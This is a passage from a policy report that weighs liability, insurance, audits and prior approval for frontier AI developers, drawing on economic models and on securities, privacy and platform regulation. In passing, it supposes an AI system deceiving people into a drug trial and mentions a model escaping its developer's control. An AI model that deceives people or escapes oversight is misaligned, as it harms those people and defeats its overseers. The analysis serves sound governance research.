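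The sponsors are also rewriting the bill. The July text, which they aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws, would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. That list omits state shutdown powers, such as the one California's experts proposed, but includes the audits a state would use to decide when to exercise them. On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a new version that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. She had not released the full text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

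Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier model safety, but thinks that divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). President Trump would still have to sign a bill, or Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto.

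## Whether penalties and corrections come soon enough and cost enough

Supporters of disclosure and penalties expect a developer to take care now because carelessness will cost it money later. Supporters of approval and of graduated orders doubt that the cost will be high enough, or come soon enough, to change the developer's decision. Economists have had much the same argument about drugs, toxic waste and air pollution since the 1980s, and their models make it possible to quantify the disagreement.

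### Four conditions

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) is the standard comparison of safety rules with liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Shavell named four factors that decide which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm can pay for the harm, whether it may escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

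Liability works well when a firm understands its activity better than officials do, because the firm chooses its own precautions and pays if it chooses badly. In frontier AI, a developer knows its own model best, but intelligence agencies know more about attackers, and neither knows much about some dangers, such as a model escaping its developer's control.

Limited assets and untraceable harm both weaken liability for catastrophic misuse. A firm with $1 billion can lose no more than $1 billion, so it has little reason to fear a $100 billion disaster more than a $1 billion one. It may also escape a lawsuit because nobody traces the harm to it. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that the victim of a cyberattack may never learn whether the attacker used an AI model.

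Liability is usually cheaper to run than inspection, since courts act only after someone is hurt, while inspectors are paid every year. Lawsuits are expensive, however. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that reaches a victim. Supervising a handful of frontier developers would cost little compared with the potential harms, so running costs are probably the condition that matters least here.

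Shavell concluded in 1984 that liability is suited to ordinary accidents, but that activities posing serious hazards to health or the environment also need direct constraints. A catastrophe caused by an AI model looks much more like a serious hazard than an ordinary accident, though officials' lack of knowledge remains a real objection to direct constraints.

### A $40 million safeguard

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) puts these conditions into a formula. A firm spends x on care, which leaves a probability p of an accident that does harm h. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p × h, but the firm minimizes x + p × q × (the smaller of h and y), where q is the chance that someone sues it for the harm and y is what the firm owns. Whenever q is below one, or y is below h, the firm spends too little on care.

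Suppose a safeguard costs $40 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $20 billion harm from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. It prevents $100 million of harm a year on average, for a net gain to society of $60 million. A developer that was sure of paying for the harm would buy the safeguard, but one that expected a court to hold it liable only 30 percent of the time would not, because it would save an average of only $30 million a year in damages. It would buy the safeguard only if it expected liability at least 40 percent of the time.

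Delay lowers the figure further. If the company pays damages five years after the harm and discounts future costs by 10 percent a year, the $30 million shrinks to about $19 million.

A $1 million fine for false disclosure, the maximum in California, would not penalize the missing safeguard itself, because the developer can avoid the fine by admitting that it has no safeguard. Even a developer that lied and was certain to be caught would pay $1 million to save $40 million. To close the gap, a penalty for going without the safeguard would have to be at least $10 million if officials collected it every time, or about $33 million if they collected it three times in ten. The European Union's maximum fine would be enough for a large company that saw even a 1 percent chance of paying it, provided that going without the safeguard violated the act.

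Disclosure may still work if customers respond to it. The developer would buy the safeguard if admitting that it lacked it cost more than $10 million a year in lost profit, and a large developer could lose that much from a few business clients. But the clients would have to care about harm to other people. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that market pressure helps most with accidents that hurt a product's own buyers, and much less with catastrophes that harm strangers.

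Lawmakers could also raise damages. Shavell shows that multiplying them by 1/q offsets the chance of escaping liability. In the example, a court would award about $67 billion for a $20 billion harm, and the developer would again value the safeguard at $100 million. This works only if the developer has $67 billion. A developer with $5 billion would value the safeguard at $25 million even if it were certain to be held liable, because it can't lose more than $5 billion.

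| Developer's position | What the safeguard is worth to it each year | Does it pay $40 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to pay for the whole harm | $100 million | Yes |
| Liable three times in ten | $30 million | No |
| Liable three times in ten, plus a certain $1 million fine for having no safeguard | $31 million | No |
| Liable three times in ten, with damages of $67 billion that it can pay | $100 million | Yes |
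| Certain to be liable, with assets of $5 billion | $25 million | No |
| Liable three times in ten, with assets of $5 billion | $7.5 million | No |

A regulator could order the safeguard, but regulators make mistakes. Suppose officials order many safeguards at $40 million each and a quarter of them do nothing. The average order still leaves society $35 million better off. The orders break even when 60 percent are useless. If approval also causes delays that cost $30 million per safeguard, they break even when 30 percent are useless. In Dario Amodei's illustration, 95 percent of compliance effort goes on items that hardly matter, which would mean a loss of $35 million per order even without delays.

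By these sums, relying on penalties makes sense if developers expect to pay at least four times in ten, can cover the harm, and know which safeguards work. They would then buy those safeguards and skip the useless ones, so a regulator could only add waste. Prior approval makes sense if developers expect to escape penalties or cannot cover the harm, and officials choose well more often than not.

Officials with graduated powers can be much less accurate, because the early orders are cheap. Suppose a proper adversarial test costs $1 million and leads to the $40 million safeguard one time in ten. Ordering the test gains society $5 million on average, even though nine tests in ten change nothing. But officials must also be able to order the safeguard, because a developer that declined it before the test might decline it afterwards.

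### Why the two kinds of power can work together

Many industries face both rules set in advance and liability for harm. American drug makers must test a medicine before the government licenses it, and patients can still sue them later. Shavell's 1983 model gives one reason for using both. Officials cannot tell how dangerous each firm is, so they set one rule that suits the average firm, and liability pushes the riskier firms to do more than the rule requires. The rule can therefore be looser than it would have to be without liability. If firms are very unlikely to pay damages, liability adds nothing and only the rule controls the risk. Frontier AI has so few developers that officials could tailor an order to each company instead of setting one rule for all.

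*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) gave a different reason, which applies even to a rich firm that is certain to be sued. Under negligence, the usual rule in accident cases, a firm pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have, so it has to guess the court's standard in advance.

Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), an earlier version of the article, models a firm that minimises C(x) + A(x) × R(x), where C is the cost of taking care x, A is the expected harm, and R is the chance that the court will demand more care than x. Extra care both reduces the harm and improves the firm's odds in court. If the firm knows the court's standard almost exactly, a little more care makes it nearly safe from liability, so it tends to take too much. If it has little idea of the standard, more care barely improves its odds, so it takes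 too little. The paper's example of a technology with an uncertain standard is genetic engineering. Frontier AI is similar today, because courts have few agreed testing standards to apply.

A developer that would otherwise skip the $40 million safeguard can have reason to install it if doing so makes a court less likely to hold it liable. The earlier calculations assumed a three in ten chance of liability with or without the safeguard. If installing it cut that chance to one in ten, the developer's expected liability would fall from $60 million a year to $10 million, saving more than the safeguard costs. This is the best economic argument for leaving the matter to the courts, but it depends on judges and juries predictably rewarding good precautions.

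A legal minimum can help when penalties and corrections come too late or cost too little. Suppose the developer's 30 percent chance of losing in court comes entirely from doubt about the standard the court will apply, and the developer thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the court would accept less than some basic level of care. If a law makes that level compulsory, the court can no longer accept less, and the developer's chance of losing rises to 45 percent. The safeguard is then worth $45 million to the developer, so it buys the safeguard even though nobody ordered it to. A rule that developers must attack their own safeguards before making claims about them could be such a minimum.

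Kolstad and colleagues conclude that such a minimum should sit below the level of care that would be best for society, since liability makes up the difference. In an industry that already takes too much care for fear of the courts, any minimum makes matters worse. They would rely on regulation alone where victims have no chance of winning in court, which they suggest may be the case for a harm so new that people only suspect it could be catastrophic. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) later found a gap in the proof and closed it with an extra assumption that they call mild.

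### Making developers pay for a catastrophe in advance

Liability works least well for harms too large for any company to pay for. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) discusses what tort law, the law of civil claims for injury, could do before and after governments regulate AI. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, describes the paper as treating tort law mostly as a gap-filler until regulation arrives. In his reply, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he proposes strict liability, under which developers pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. He would also require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, and let juries punish developers for near misses.

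Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a drug trial and deceives 100 people into taking part. Each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Weil would add $20 million in punitive damages for each victim, so that the developer pays the $2 billion while it still can.

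That award is 200 times the victims' losses. Weil concedes that courts dislike such high multiples and normally require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, but thinks state courts or legislatures could change both rules. Critics can object that juries cannot estimate a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe. Weil replies that a regulator must make the same estimate, at least implicitly, before any failure has revealed how the system behaves. This is a fair point against approval schemes, but a weaker one against an auditor's order to repeat a test, which needs no such estimate.

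Weil acknowledges in *The limits of liability* (2024) that the scheme fails if a catastrophe comes without a near miss first. In the comments on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a LessWrong post, he also accepts that developers might learn to prevent small failures without doing much to prevent large ones. He would therefore tie punitive damages closely to how much preventing the small harm would also help prevent the large one. He was still defending the main proposal in February 2026, when Harvard College advertised his talk on it.

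Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor who co-wrote the article that Weil had answered, disagrees about strict liability. His *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a developer with $5 billion in assets choosing precautions against a $200 billion harm. Basic precautions cost $10 million and leave a 1 percent risk, while better ones cost $50 million and leave a 0.5 percent risk. The extra $40 million would spare society $1 billion on average. Under strict liability, it would save the developer only $25 million on average, because the developer can't lose more than its assets, so the developer stays with the basic precautions.

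Under negligence, the better set might also persuade a jury that the developer was careful, which Ramakrishnan considers a significant incentive. The strength of that incentive depends on how likely the jury is to be persuaded. A developer sure to lose with the basic set would buy the better one only if it then expected a more than 60% chance of winning.

Ramakrishnan thinks that no liability rule can fix two other problems. First, a company that looks for dangers creates evidence for future plaintiffs, so the prospect of lawsuits discourages it from looking. In the case of the invalid safeguard test, an engineer who proposes a tougher test is also proposing to create a document that could be used against the company in court. Second, a company that already faces a ruinous claim may gamble on a risky new model in the hope of earning enough to survive.

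Legislatures could reduce the first problem by raising damages for developers that fail to hire independent auditors. Ramakrishnan considers this but doubts it would be enough. He wants neutral experts or officials to have legal power to check developers before harm occurs. In 2024 he argued that such regulation might be premature, but he changed his mind because "highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging".

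### Whether insurers could do the checking

Insurance would replace the remote risk of a lawsuit with a yearly premium. If a developer was certain to be liable for the $20 billion harm, an insurer covering all of it would charge about $200 million a year without the safeguard and $100 million with it, ignoring the insurer's own costs and profit. The developer would install the safeguard to save $100 million. But the insurer would charge the same premium either way if it couldn't tell whether the safeguard was in place and working. Insurance also doesn't help with harms that victims never trace to a developer. If the chance of being held liable were three in ten, the safeguard would lower the premium by only $30 million.

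Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers will struggle to get the information they need. Cyber insurers lacked good data on attacks, relied on questionnaires that missed technical details, and usually set premiums by a client's revenue or industry, so clients that improved their security often saved nothing. When ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many premiums. The lawyers insurers supplied after an attack sometimes did not want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, in case the record helped a plaintiff. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore prefer reporting laws like California's. In a reply published by the Institute for Law & AI, an employee of an AI insurer points to several start-ups competing to price AI risk.

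Trout also works for an AI insurer, and agrees that the present market is inadequate. Existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, so the economy is largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe. No company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover. The richest developers could pay that much themselves, and Trout thinks insurance would help them mainly by countering overconfidence and the race for customers. Trout proposes a legal requirement to insure against catastrophes only, preferably through one specialised insurer or a mutual owned jointly by the developers, since competing insurers may lower their standards to win clients.

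CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that state insurance commissioners have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. If Congress made insurance compulsory while insurers were refusing to sell it, smaller developers might have to stop releasing models. Weil admits that his own insurance requirement is partly ex ante, because a developer that can neither buy insurance nor raise the capital to insure itself could not deploy. Insurers would in effect be licensing the developers that cannot insure themselves.

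### How long a false claim can stand

Correction after the event also takes time. Suppose the developer in the safeguard example publishes its unsupported claim the day after an outside check ends, and releases a new model every two months.

| Outside check | Longest wait for the check | Longest wait for a public result | New models in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual audit, as Illinois will require | 12 months, plus the auditor's working time | About 13 months, plus the working time | 6 |
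| Six-monthly report, as in the FRONTIER Act | 6 months | About 7 months | 3 |
| Report after an incident or a change in the evidence | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Incident reports have the shortest deadlines, 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, but the time starts running only when someone discovers a reportable incident. An invalid test is not a reportable incident, so a safety claim based on one could stand until an attacker got through. Regular checks have a known maximum delay, which is a good reason to have them as well as incident reports.

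Actual reviews take a while too. METR published its reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in the autumn, roughly three months after the mid-July models it covered. Lawsuits are slower. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and complaints that Ramakrishnan cites allege that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch ahead of Google. The earliest complaint dates from August 2025, 15 months after the release. OpenAI answered that its testing had been thorough and pointed to its published safety scorecard.

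In the example, every month without the safeguard costs society about $5 million, so a 13-month wait costs $65 million and a seven-month wait $35 million. Requiring approval before release would avoid this loss if officials spotted the flaw, but it would not justify much delay, because holding back a popular model for a month could easily cost its users more than $65 million. If the potential harm were $1 trillion instead of $20 billion, the same safeguard would be worth more than $400 million a month, and a short delay would be much easier to justify. People may therefore disagree about prior approval only because they disagree about the size of the worst case.

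Delay also limits what officials can do. Ramakrishnan notes that in April 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted that within 18 months Chinese developers would release open models that could hack as well as Anthropic's newest model. An annual audit could use up most of that period. Once such models were out, officials could still correct a developer's claim, but withdrawing its model would no longer keep the ability from attackers.

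Periodic checks look even slower when internal deployment is counted. If engineers use a model for three months before its release, and a successor replaces it two months after, it is in use for five months. An annual or six-monthly audit could easily fall outside that period. California's quarterly summaries would arrive within it, but without an outside check. Amodei has suggested that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successors. That would give an outside tester time to find a bad safeguard test, if the law also required outside testing.

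## Corrected disclosures in company accounts and online platforms

American securities law, which Congress began building after the stock market crash of 1929, has the longest record of making companies correct what they publish. People who design AI audits often borrow from it. *Financial Assurance* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, treats financial accounting as the obvious model for checking AI systems. PwC, which sells audits, told the agency to regard financial accounting as the gold standard. Securities law corrects a good deal of misleading disclosure, but it also lets the SEC hold up a share sale beforehand, so corrections alone do not explain its results.

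### From the auditor's opinion to the restatement

A public company prepares its annual accounts under common rules set by the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private nonprofit whose standards the SEC recognizes. The chief executive and finance chief must certify the accounts, and knowingly making a false certification is a crime. An outside auditor tests a sample of the evidence and gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair in all material respects. The SEC generally rejects annual accounts if the auditor has reservations about them, so a company usually settles a disputed figure with its auditor before investors see it. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would not have this leverage over a developer.

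Larger companies also need an auditor's opinion on their internal controls, the routines that should prevent or catch errors. One such control is not letting the person who approves a payment also record it. Congress required this audit in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. The auditor may report a serious weakness in the controls even if every figure in the accounts is right, much as an AI auditor might criticise a developer's testing without finding a false claim.

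Fewer companies may soon have to pay for this check. According to Mondaq's *The New SEC Agenda*, the SEC proposed in May 2026 to require it only of companies with at least $2 billion of publicly held shares, which would exempt about 80 percent of public companies. The law firm A&O Shearman expects final versions of the SEC's main proposals in early 2027 and doubts that they will all outlast the present administration (*The SEC’s Public Company Agenda*, 2026).

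The SEC's own staff also check filings, and must review each reporting company at least once every three years, according to the SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019). They may examine a whole filing, only the financial statements or a single issue. If something seems to break the rules or is unclear, they can send a comment letter asking the company to explain it, amend the filing or improve later filings. The company can defend its wording, and the staff often accept its explanation.

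SEC reviews took an average of 48 days from 2019 through 2023, and 54 days in 2023 alone, according to Deloitte's *Comment Letters per Review and Days to Complete a Review*. The SEC then waits at least 20 business days before publishing the letters, so investors may read about a doubtful statement nearly three months after the staff first questioned it. By then, a developer that releases a model every two months would have replaced the model in question.

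If the company or its auditor later finds a material error, the company must publish corrected accounts, known as a restatement. It must also warn investors within four business days that they can no longer rely on the old accounts. The warning often comes weeks before anyone knows the right figures. Listed companies must also take back any executive bonuses that depended on the wrong figures, even if the executives did nothing wrong.

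For more serious misstatements, the SEC can seek fines and shareholders can sue. Federal law also lets the SEC order a company to stop a violation and take steps to comply by a set date. In urgent cases, it can issue a temporary order before proceedings end. Liability is strictest for statements that companies make to sell new shares. The company must compensate buyers for a material misstatement even if it acted honestly, though its directors and auditor can avoid liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, a developer that made a reasonable mistake in good faith owes nothing. The safety statements in Anthropic's 2026 share-offering filing therefore carried a greater legal risk than the same words would in a model report.

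### Holding up a share sale

A company may not sell new shares to the public until its registration statement, which contains the prospectus, takes effect. Under the U.S. Code, the statement takes effect on the twentieth day after filing, and each amendment restarts the count. Most companies add a clause that postpones the date until SEC staff have finished their review. Once the company has answered all the staff's comments, it asks the SEC to declare the statement effective.

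The SEC can refuse to let a plainly incomplete or inaccurate registration statement take effect until the company amends it. If the SEC later finds that the statement is untrue or misleading, it can issue a stop order, which suspends the registration until the company corrects the statement. To decide whether to issue one, officials may demand the company's books and question people under oath, and refusing to cooperate is a ground for the order. Officials seldom need to go so far. According to the SEC's *Division to Release through EDGAR Serious Deficiencies Letters* (2018), staff put off reviewing a seriously deficient filing until the company has fixed it.

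The regime therefore combines ex ante and ex post powers. A company that ignores a comment on its share offering cannot raise the money, but if it ignores a comment on its annual report, it risks only an enforcement case.

A similar rule for AI would forbid a release until officials had cleared the model report. They would check the claims without deciding whether the model was safe enough. In the safeguard example, they might ask which tests supported the claim, and the developer could either run a proper adversarial test or delete the claim. If it chose deletion, it could release the model without knowing whether the safeguards worked. Investors who noticed such a gap in a prospectus would offer less for the shares, but the future victims of an attack do not read model reports and cannot opt out of the risk.

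### What comment letters change

Johnston and Petacchi (2017), in *Regulatory Oversight of Financial Reporting*, found that more than 17 percent of the cases in their sample led the company to amend its filing at once. Most of the other companies presumably satisfied the staff with an explanation or a promise about future filings. After the exchange ended, share prices responded more strongly to profit announcements, which suggests that investors found the figures more informative.

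Reviews seem to have more effect when they are public. The SEC kept its letters private until 2004, when it unexpectedly announced that it would publish them. On the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Miguel Duro, Jonas Heese and Gaizka Ormazabal describe obtaining the earlier letters through freedom-of-information requests and comparing the private reviews with the public ones. They measured how strongly each company's share price reacted to its profit announcements in the 360 days before and after a review began. The reaction grew by about 10 percent around public reviews and did not clearly change around private ones. Companies were also less likely to need a restatement after a public review. The effect on share prices was stronger where committed institutional investors, who watch a company closely, held more of the shares.

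After 2004 the SEC also wrote shorter letters and employed relatively more supervisors, and auditors began testing internal controls at about the same time, so publicity may not explain the whole effect. But the result still raises a concern for AI audits, because the public usually gets only a summary or a redacted copy.

A regulator's letters about wording can also affect a company's conduct. *SEC comment letters improved disclosures and tax payments, study finds* (Diepenbrock, 2017) describes a study by Tom Kubick and his co-authors of SEC letters about tax from 2004 to 2012. Companies that received a letter wrote more about their taxes, and the share of profit they paid in cash tax then rose by about 1.5 percentage points. For a company with $1 billion in profit, that is $15 million a year. The SEC was more likely to write to companies that avoided more tax, and some of those might have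 paid more the next year anyway. Companies in the same industries that received no letter reported a higher tax expense but paid no more cash.

In *The Switch Up*, Cunningham, Johnson and colleagues (2016) studied companies whose profits had only just met or beaten a target, since these are the most likely to have manipulated their figures. For two years after a letter from the SEC's staff, these companies relied less on accounting tricks, such as drawing on hidden reserves. They relied more on real business decisions that improve the figures, such as changing the timing of optional spending, which the staff rarely question. A developer under similar scrutiny might stop overstating its safeguard tests but cut safety work that no report has to describe.

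SEC comment letters can also help companies that don't receive them. An audit firm learns from its clients' letters what the SEC objects to, and *The spillover effect of SEC comment letters through audit firms* gives evidence that this knowledge reaches the firm's other clients. An AI auditor that found a bad testing method at one client could similarly warn its other clients, if its confidentiality terms allowed.

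### What a restatement costs

Palmrose, Richardson and Scholz (2004), in *Determinants of market reactions to restatement announcements*, examined 403 restatements from 1995 to 1999. After adjusting for market movements, the companies' shares fell by about 9 percent over two days, and by more if the restatement involved fraud.

That reaction weakened as restatements became common. Scholz (2008), in *The Changing Nature and Consequences of Public Company Financial Restatements*, analysed 6,633 restatements for the US Treasury. The yearly number rose from 90 in 1997 to 1,577 in 2006, while the average fall in the share price shrank from 9.5 percent in 1997–2000 to 1.3 percent in 2001–2006. A 1.3 percent fall is still $130 million for a company worth $10 billion. The falls shrank partly because fraud was a factor in 29 percent of restatements in 1997 but 2 percent in 2006, and investors also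 reacted less to fraud itself in the later years.

In the worst cases the cost is much larger. Among 585 companies that the SEC pursued for financial misrepresentation between 1978 and 2002, legal penalties averaged $23.5 million each. Estimated reputational losses, from lost sales and higher contracting and financing costs, were more than 7.5 times as large. These figures are good evidence for relying on reputation, but the companies had misled the people they did business with, who could respond by leaving. An AI developer may lose less if its false claim exposes people it does no business with to an attack.

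Errors can also stand for a long time. By 2006 the average restatement corrected nearly two years of accounts. Restatements have since become rarer. There were 391 in 2025, 18 percent fewer than in 2024 and the second-lowest total in 20 years, according to Ideagen's *Financial restatements report*. The decline means either that companies make fewer errors or that people find fewer of them.

A new auditor may notice errors in a company's accounts that the old one accepted. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board regulates auditors in the United States. In its data for 2005 to 2024, 29 percent of companies with a major restatement had changed auditor in the year before, compared with 11 percent of companies generally. Troubled companies may also change auditors more often, which could explain some of the difference. Illinois lets an AI developer keep the same auditor every year.

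### Inspecting the auditors

Enron used partnerships run by its finance chief to hide debts and losses, and Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest audit firms, approved its accounts. Enron corrected several years of accounts in November 2001 and filed for bankruptcy within a month. Congress responded by creating the PCAOB, a nonprofit that inspects auditors under the SEC's oversight. The PCAOB can penalise auditors and must publish a report on each inspection. It annually inspects firms that audit at least 100 public companies.

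The most serious findings concern audits in which the auditor did not have enough evidence for its opinion, though the accounts may still be right. The test in the safeguard example likewise could not support the claim. Auditing standards require the firm to do the missing work promptly if its opinion no longer has enough support and investors are probably still relying on it. The table shows how often inspectors found such a deficiency, using figures from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

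| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Inspectors mostly pick audits that they consider risky, so these rates probably overstate how common the fault is. Smaller firms tend to do worse than the Big Four, the first four in the table. The PCAOB put the rate across all the firms it inspected at 39 percent in 2024, down from 46 percent in 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported that inspectors found faults in 66 percent of the brokerage firm audits they checked in 2025. Other countries have similar problems. Thomson Reuters' *Global audit regulators report slight rise in inspection findings in 2025 survey* reported that regulators in an international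 survey had at least one finding in 292 of 836 inspected audits, about 35 percent. AI auditors do not yet have the detailed standards and regular inspections that financial auditors have had for two decades, so a clean report from one deserves some caution.

The PCAOB at first keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's quality control private, and publishes them only if the firm has not dealt with them within a year. A regulator of AI auditors could do the same, perhaps with a shorter deadline.

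The Big Four's combined rate fell from 20 percent to 8 percent in one year, but the improvement may not be real. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, is sceptical in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). He estimates that so large a fall had a 1 in 14,000 probability of happening by chance, and points out that the SEC had meanwhile replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members. He suspects that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings from draft reports, but admits that this is speculation because the law keeps the drafts secret. A change in how inspectors chose audits could also explain part of the fall.

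The PCAOB is weaker than it was. It survived an attempt in Congress to abolish it in 2025, but Canadian Accountant reports that it then lost 9 percent of its budget and about 5 percent of its staff. Its penalties fell by half in 2025, to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that the board has since proposed to drop a rule requiring the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control. In November 2026 it divided its enforcement staff into five specialised units, including a "Super Intelligence Unit", according to Ceresney, June and Flinn's *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (2026). California's agency for IVOs, or a federal one, could weaken in the same way. If it then reported fewer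 bad AI audits, outsiders would not know whether the auditors had improved.

Inspecting auditors does not help much if they accept forged evidence. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. EY had approved the accounts for about ten years. The Financial Times reported that for more than three of those years EY had relied on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard instead of asking a Singapore bank directly. Germany's financial regulator had banned new bets against the shares and filed a criminal complaint against journalists who had questioned the company. An AI auditor who reads only the test logs that a developer supplies runs the same risk. The auditor can check the results directly by rerunning some of the tests, which Brundage and colleagues expect at their second assurance level.

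### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer law, accused Facebook of telling users that their information was private and then repeatedly sharing it. Facebook settled, and the order, which became final in 2012, barred it from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. PwC carried out the assessments.

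In 2014 the academic Aleksandr Kogan used a quiz app to collect data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. Fewer than 300,000 people had installed the app, but it could also read their friends' data. Kogan passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook learned of this in December 2015. PwC nevertheless concluded, in its assessment of the two years to February 2017, that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively enough to give reasonable assurance. The public learned the scale of the affair from newspapers in March 2018.

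PwC had tested a list of controls that Facebook's managers had described. The FTC's 2019 settlement, under which Facebook paid $5 billion, requires the assessor to gather its own evidence and not rely mainly on what managers say. It also lets the FTC approve or remove the assessor, and requires Facebook to review the privacy risks of each new product before launching it. In May 2023 the FTC said that the new assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. This is one case, and Meta, as the company is now called, disputed the FTC's conclusions, but it suggests that assessors find more when they collect evidence independently.

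The FTC could ask for so much money because Facebook had broken an existing order. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. An early order about a small fault can therefore expose a company to a much larger penalty for a later one, which is an argument for graduated powers.

Ordinary securities law did not produce a prompt correction either. In 2019 Facebook paid the SEC $100 million to settle charges that for more than two years its filings had described misuse of users' data as something that might happen, although it knew this had already happened. Facebook's shares fell when the news came out but recovered within about two months.

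### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. These companies must assess and reduce large-scale risks, such as the spread of illegal content, and pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The company then has one month to write a report on how it will carry out the recommendations. It may reject a recommendation, but it must give its reasons and describe what it will do instead. It must publish the audit report and its own report within three months of receiving the audit.

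The strictest rules began to apply to the first platforms in August 2023, and their first audit reports became public in November 2024. Several auditors gave negative conclusions on particular duties. Auditors had little agreed guidance on the broadest duties, such as the duty to take reasonable and effective measures against risks, so two auditors could judge similar conduct differently.

The audits did not lead to the first fine. The European Commission opened its case against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023 and sent preliminary findings in July 2024, before any audit report was public. It fined X €120 million in December 2025 for a misleading "verified" badge, a poor advertising database and obstacles to researchers who wanted data.

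A threat to suspend a product worked much faster. In April 2024 the Commission objected that TikTok had launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, without first assessing the risks, and proposed to suspend the rewards. TikTok withdrew them within days, and in August it made a binding commitment not to bring them back in the Union. The feature was new and small, so TikTok gave up less by withdrawing it than X would have by changing the badge it sold to subscribers. But the case shows that a credible power over conduct can speed up a correction.

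### What AI safety claims have and lack

Accountants share a set of rules, so the SEC's staff can point to the one a company seems to have broken. Farley and Lansang (2025) write in *AI Auditing* that AI audits lack universally accepted standards, and they want the government to require audits and oversee the auditors. It may take years to agree on how much danger is acceptable, but rules about evidence could come sooner. A PCAOB inspector can see that an auditor never checked the inventory in a warehouse without knowing the company's true profit. Similarly, an inspector could find missing checks in the records of the safeguard test without knowing how safe the model is.

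Fewer readers also have a reason to react to a corrected safety claim than to corrected accounts. Investors study accounts because an error costs them money, and they can sell their shares within minutes. An AI developer's business customers have less to lose when its model harms strangers. The difference is smaller if the developer is listed on a stock market, because its shareholders would lose money from a large lawsuit or a government order.

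Liability for false safety claims is weaker than for false company accounts, at least in the United States. California's fines are small compared with what securities buyers can recover. The European Union's fines are large enough to matter, but the power to impose them on AI developers is only a few months old.

Public disclosure is harder to copy in AI auditing. Comment letters on company accounts seem to have worked better once investors could read them, and accounts contain few details that would help a criminal, whereas an audit report on a weak safeguard may contain many. Money can also repair much more of the damage from false accounts than from an attack on a hospital's computers.

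The four-day warning to investors would be the easiest to apply to AI developers. Within days of an auditor's finding, a developer could tell customers and officials to stop relying on a particular claim, without describing the flaw or waiting for new test results. The notice might still help attackers work out where to look, so the developer would need to tighten its filters first, which a rule that covers only statements cannot require.

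## Orders and inspections in pollution control and banking

Pollution regulators and bank supervisors can order a company to change what it does as well as what it publishes. Two randomised experiments in Gujarat, India, tested what makes such powers effective. The longer record in banking includes the 2023 failure of Silicon Valley Bank, whose supervisors had found many of its faults well before it collapsed.

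### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board can close a plant or order a utility to disconnect it, and does so fairly often. About 10 percent of the plants in the first experiment lost a utility connection in the year before it began.

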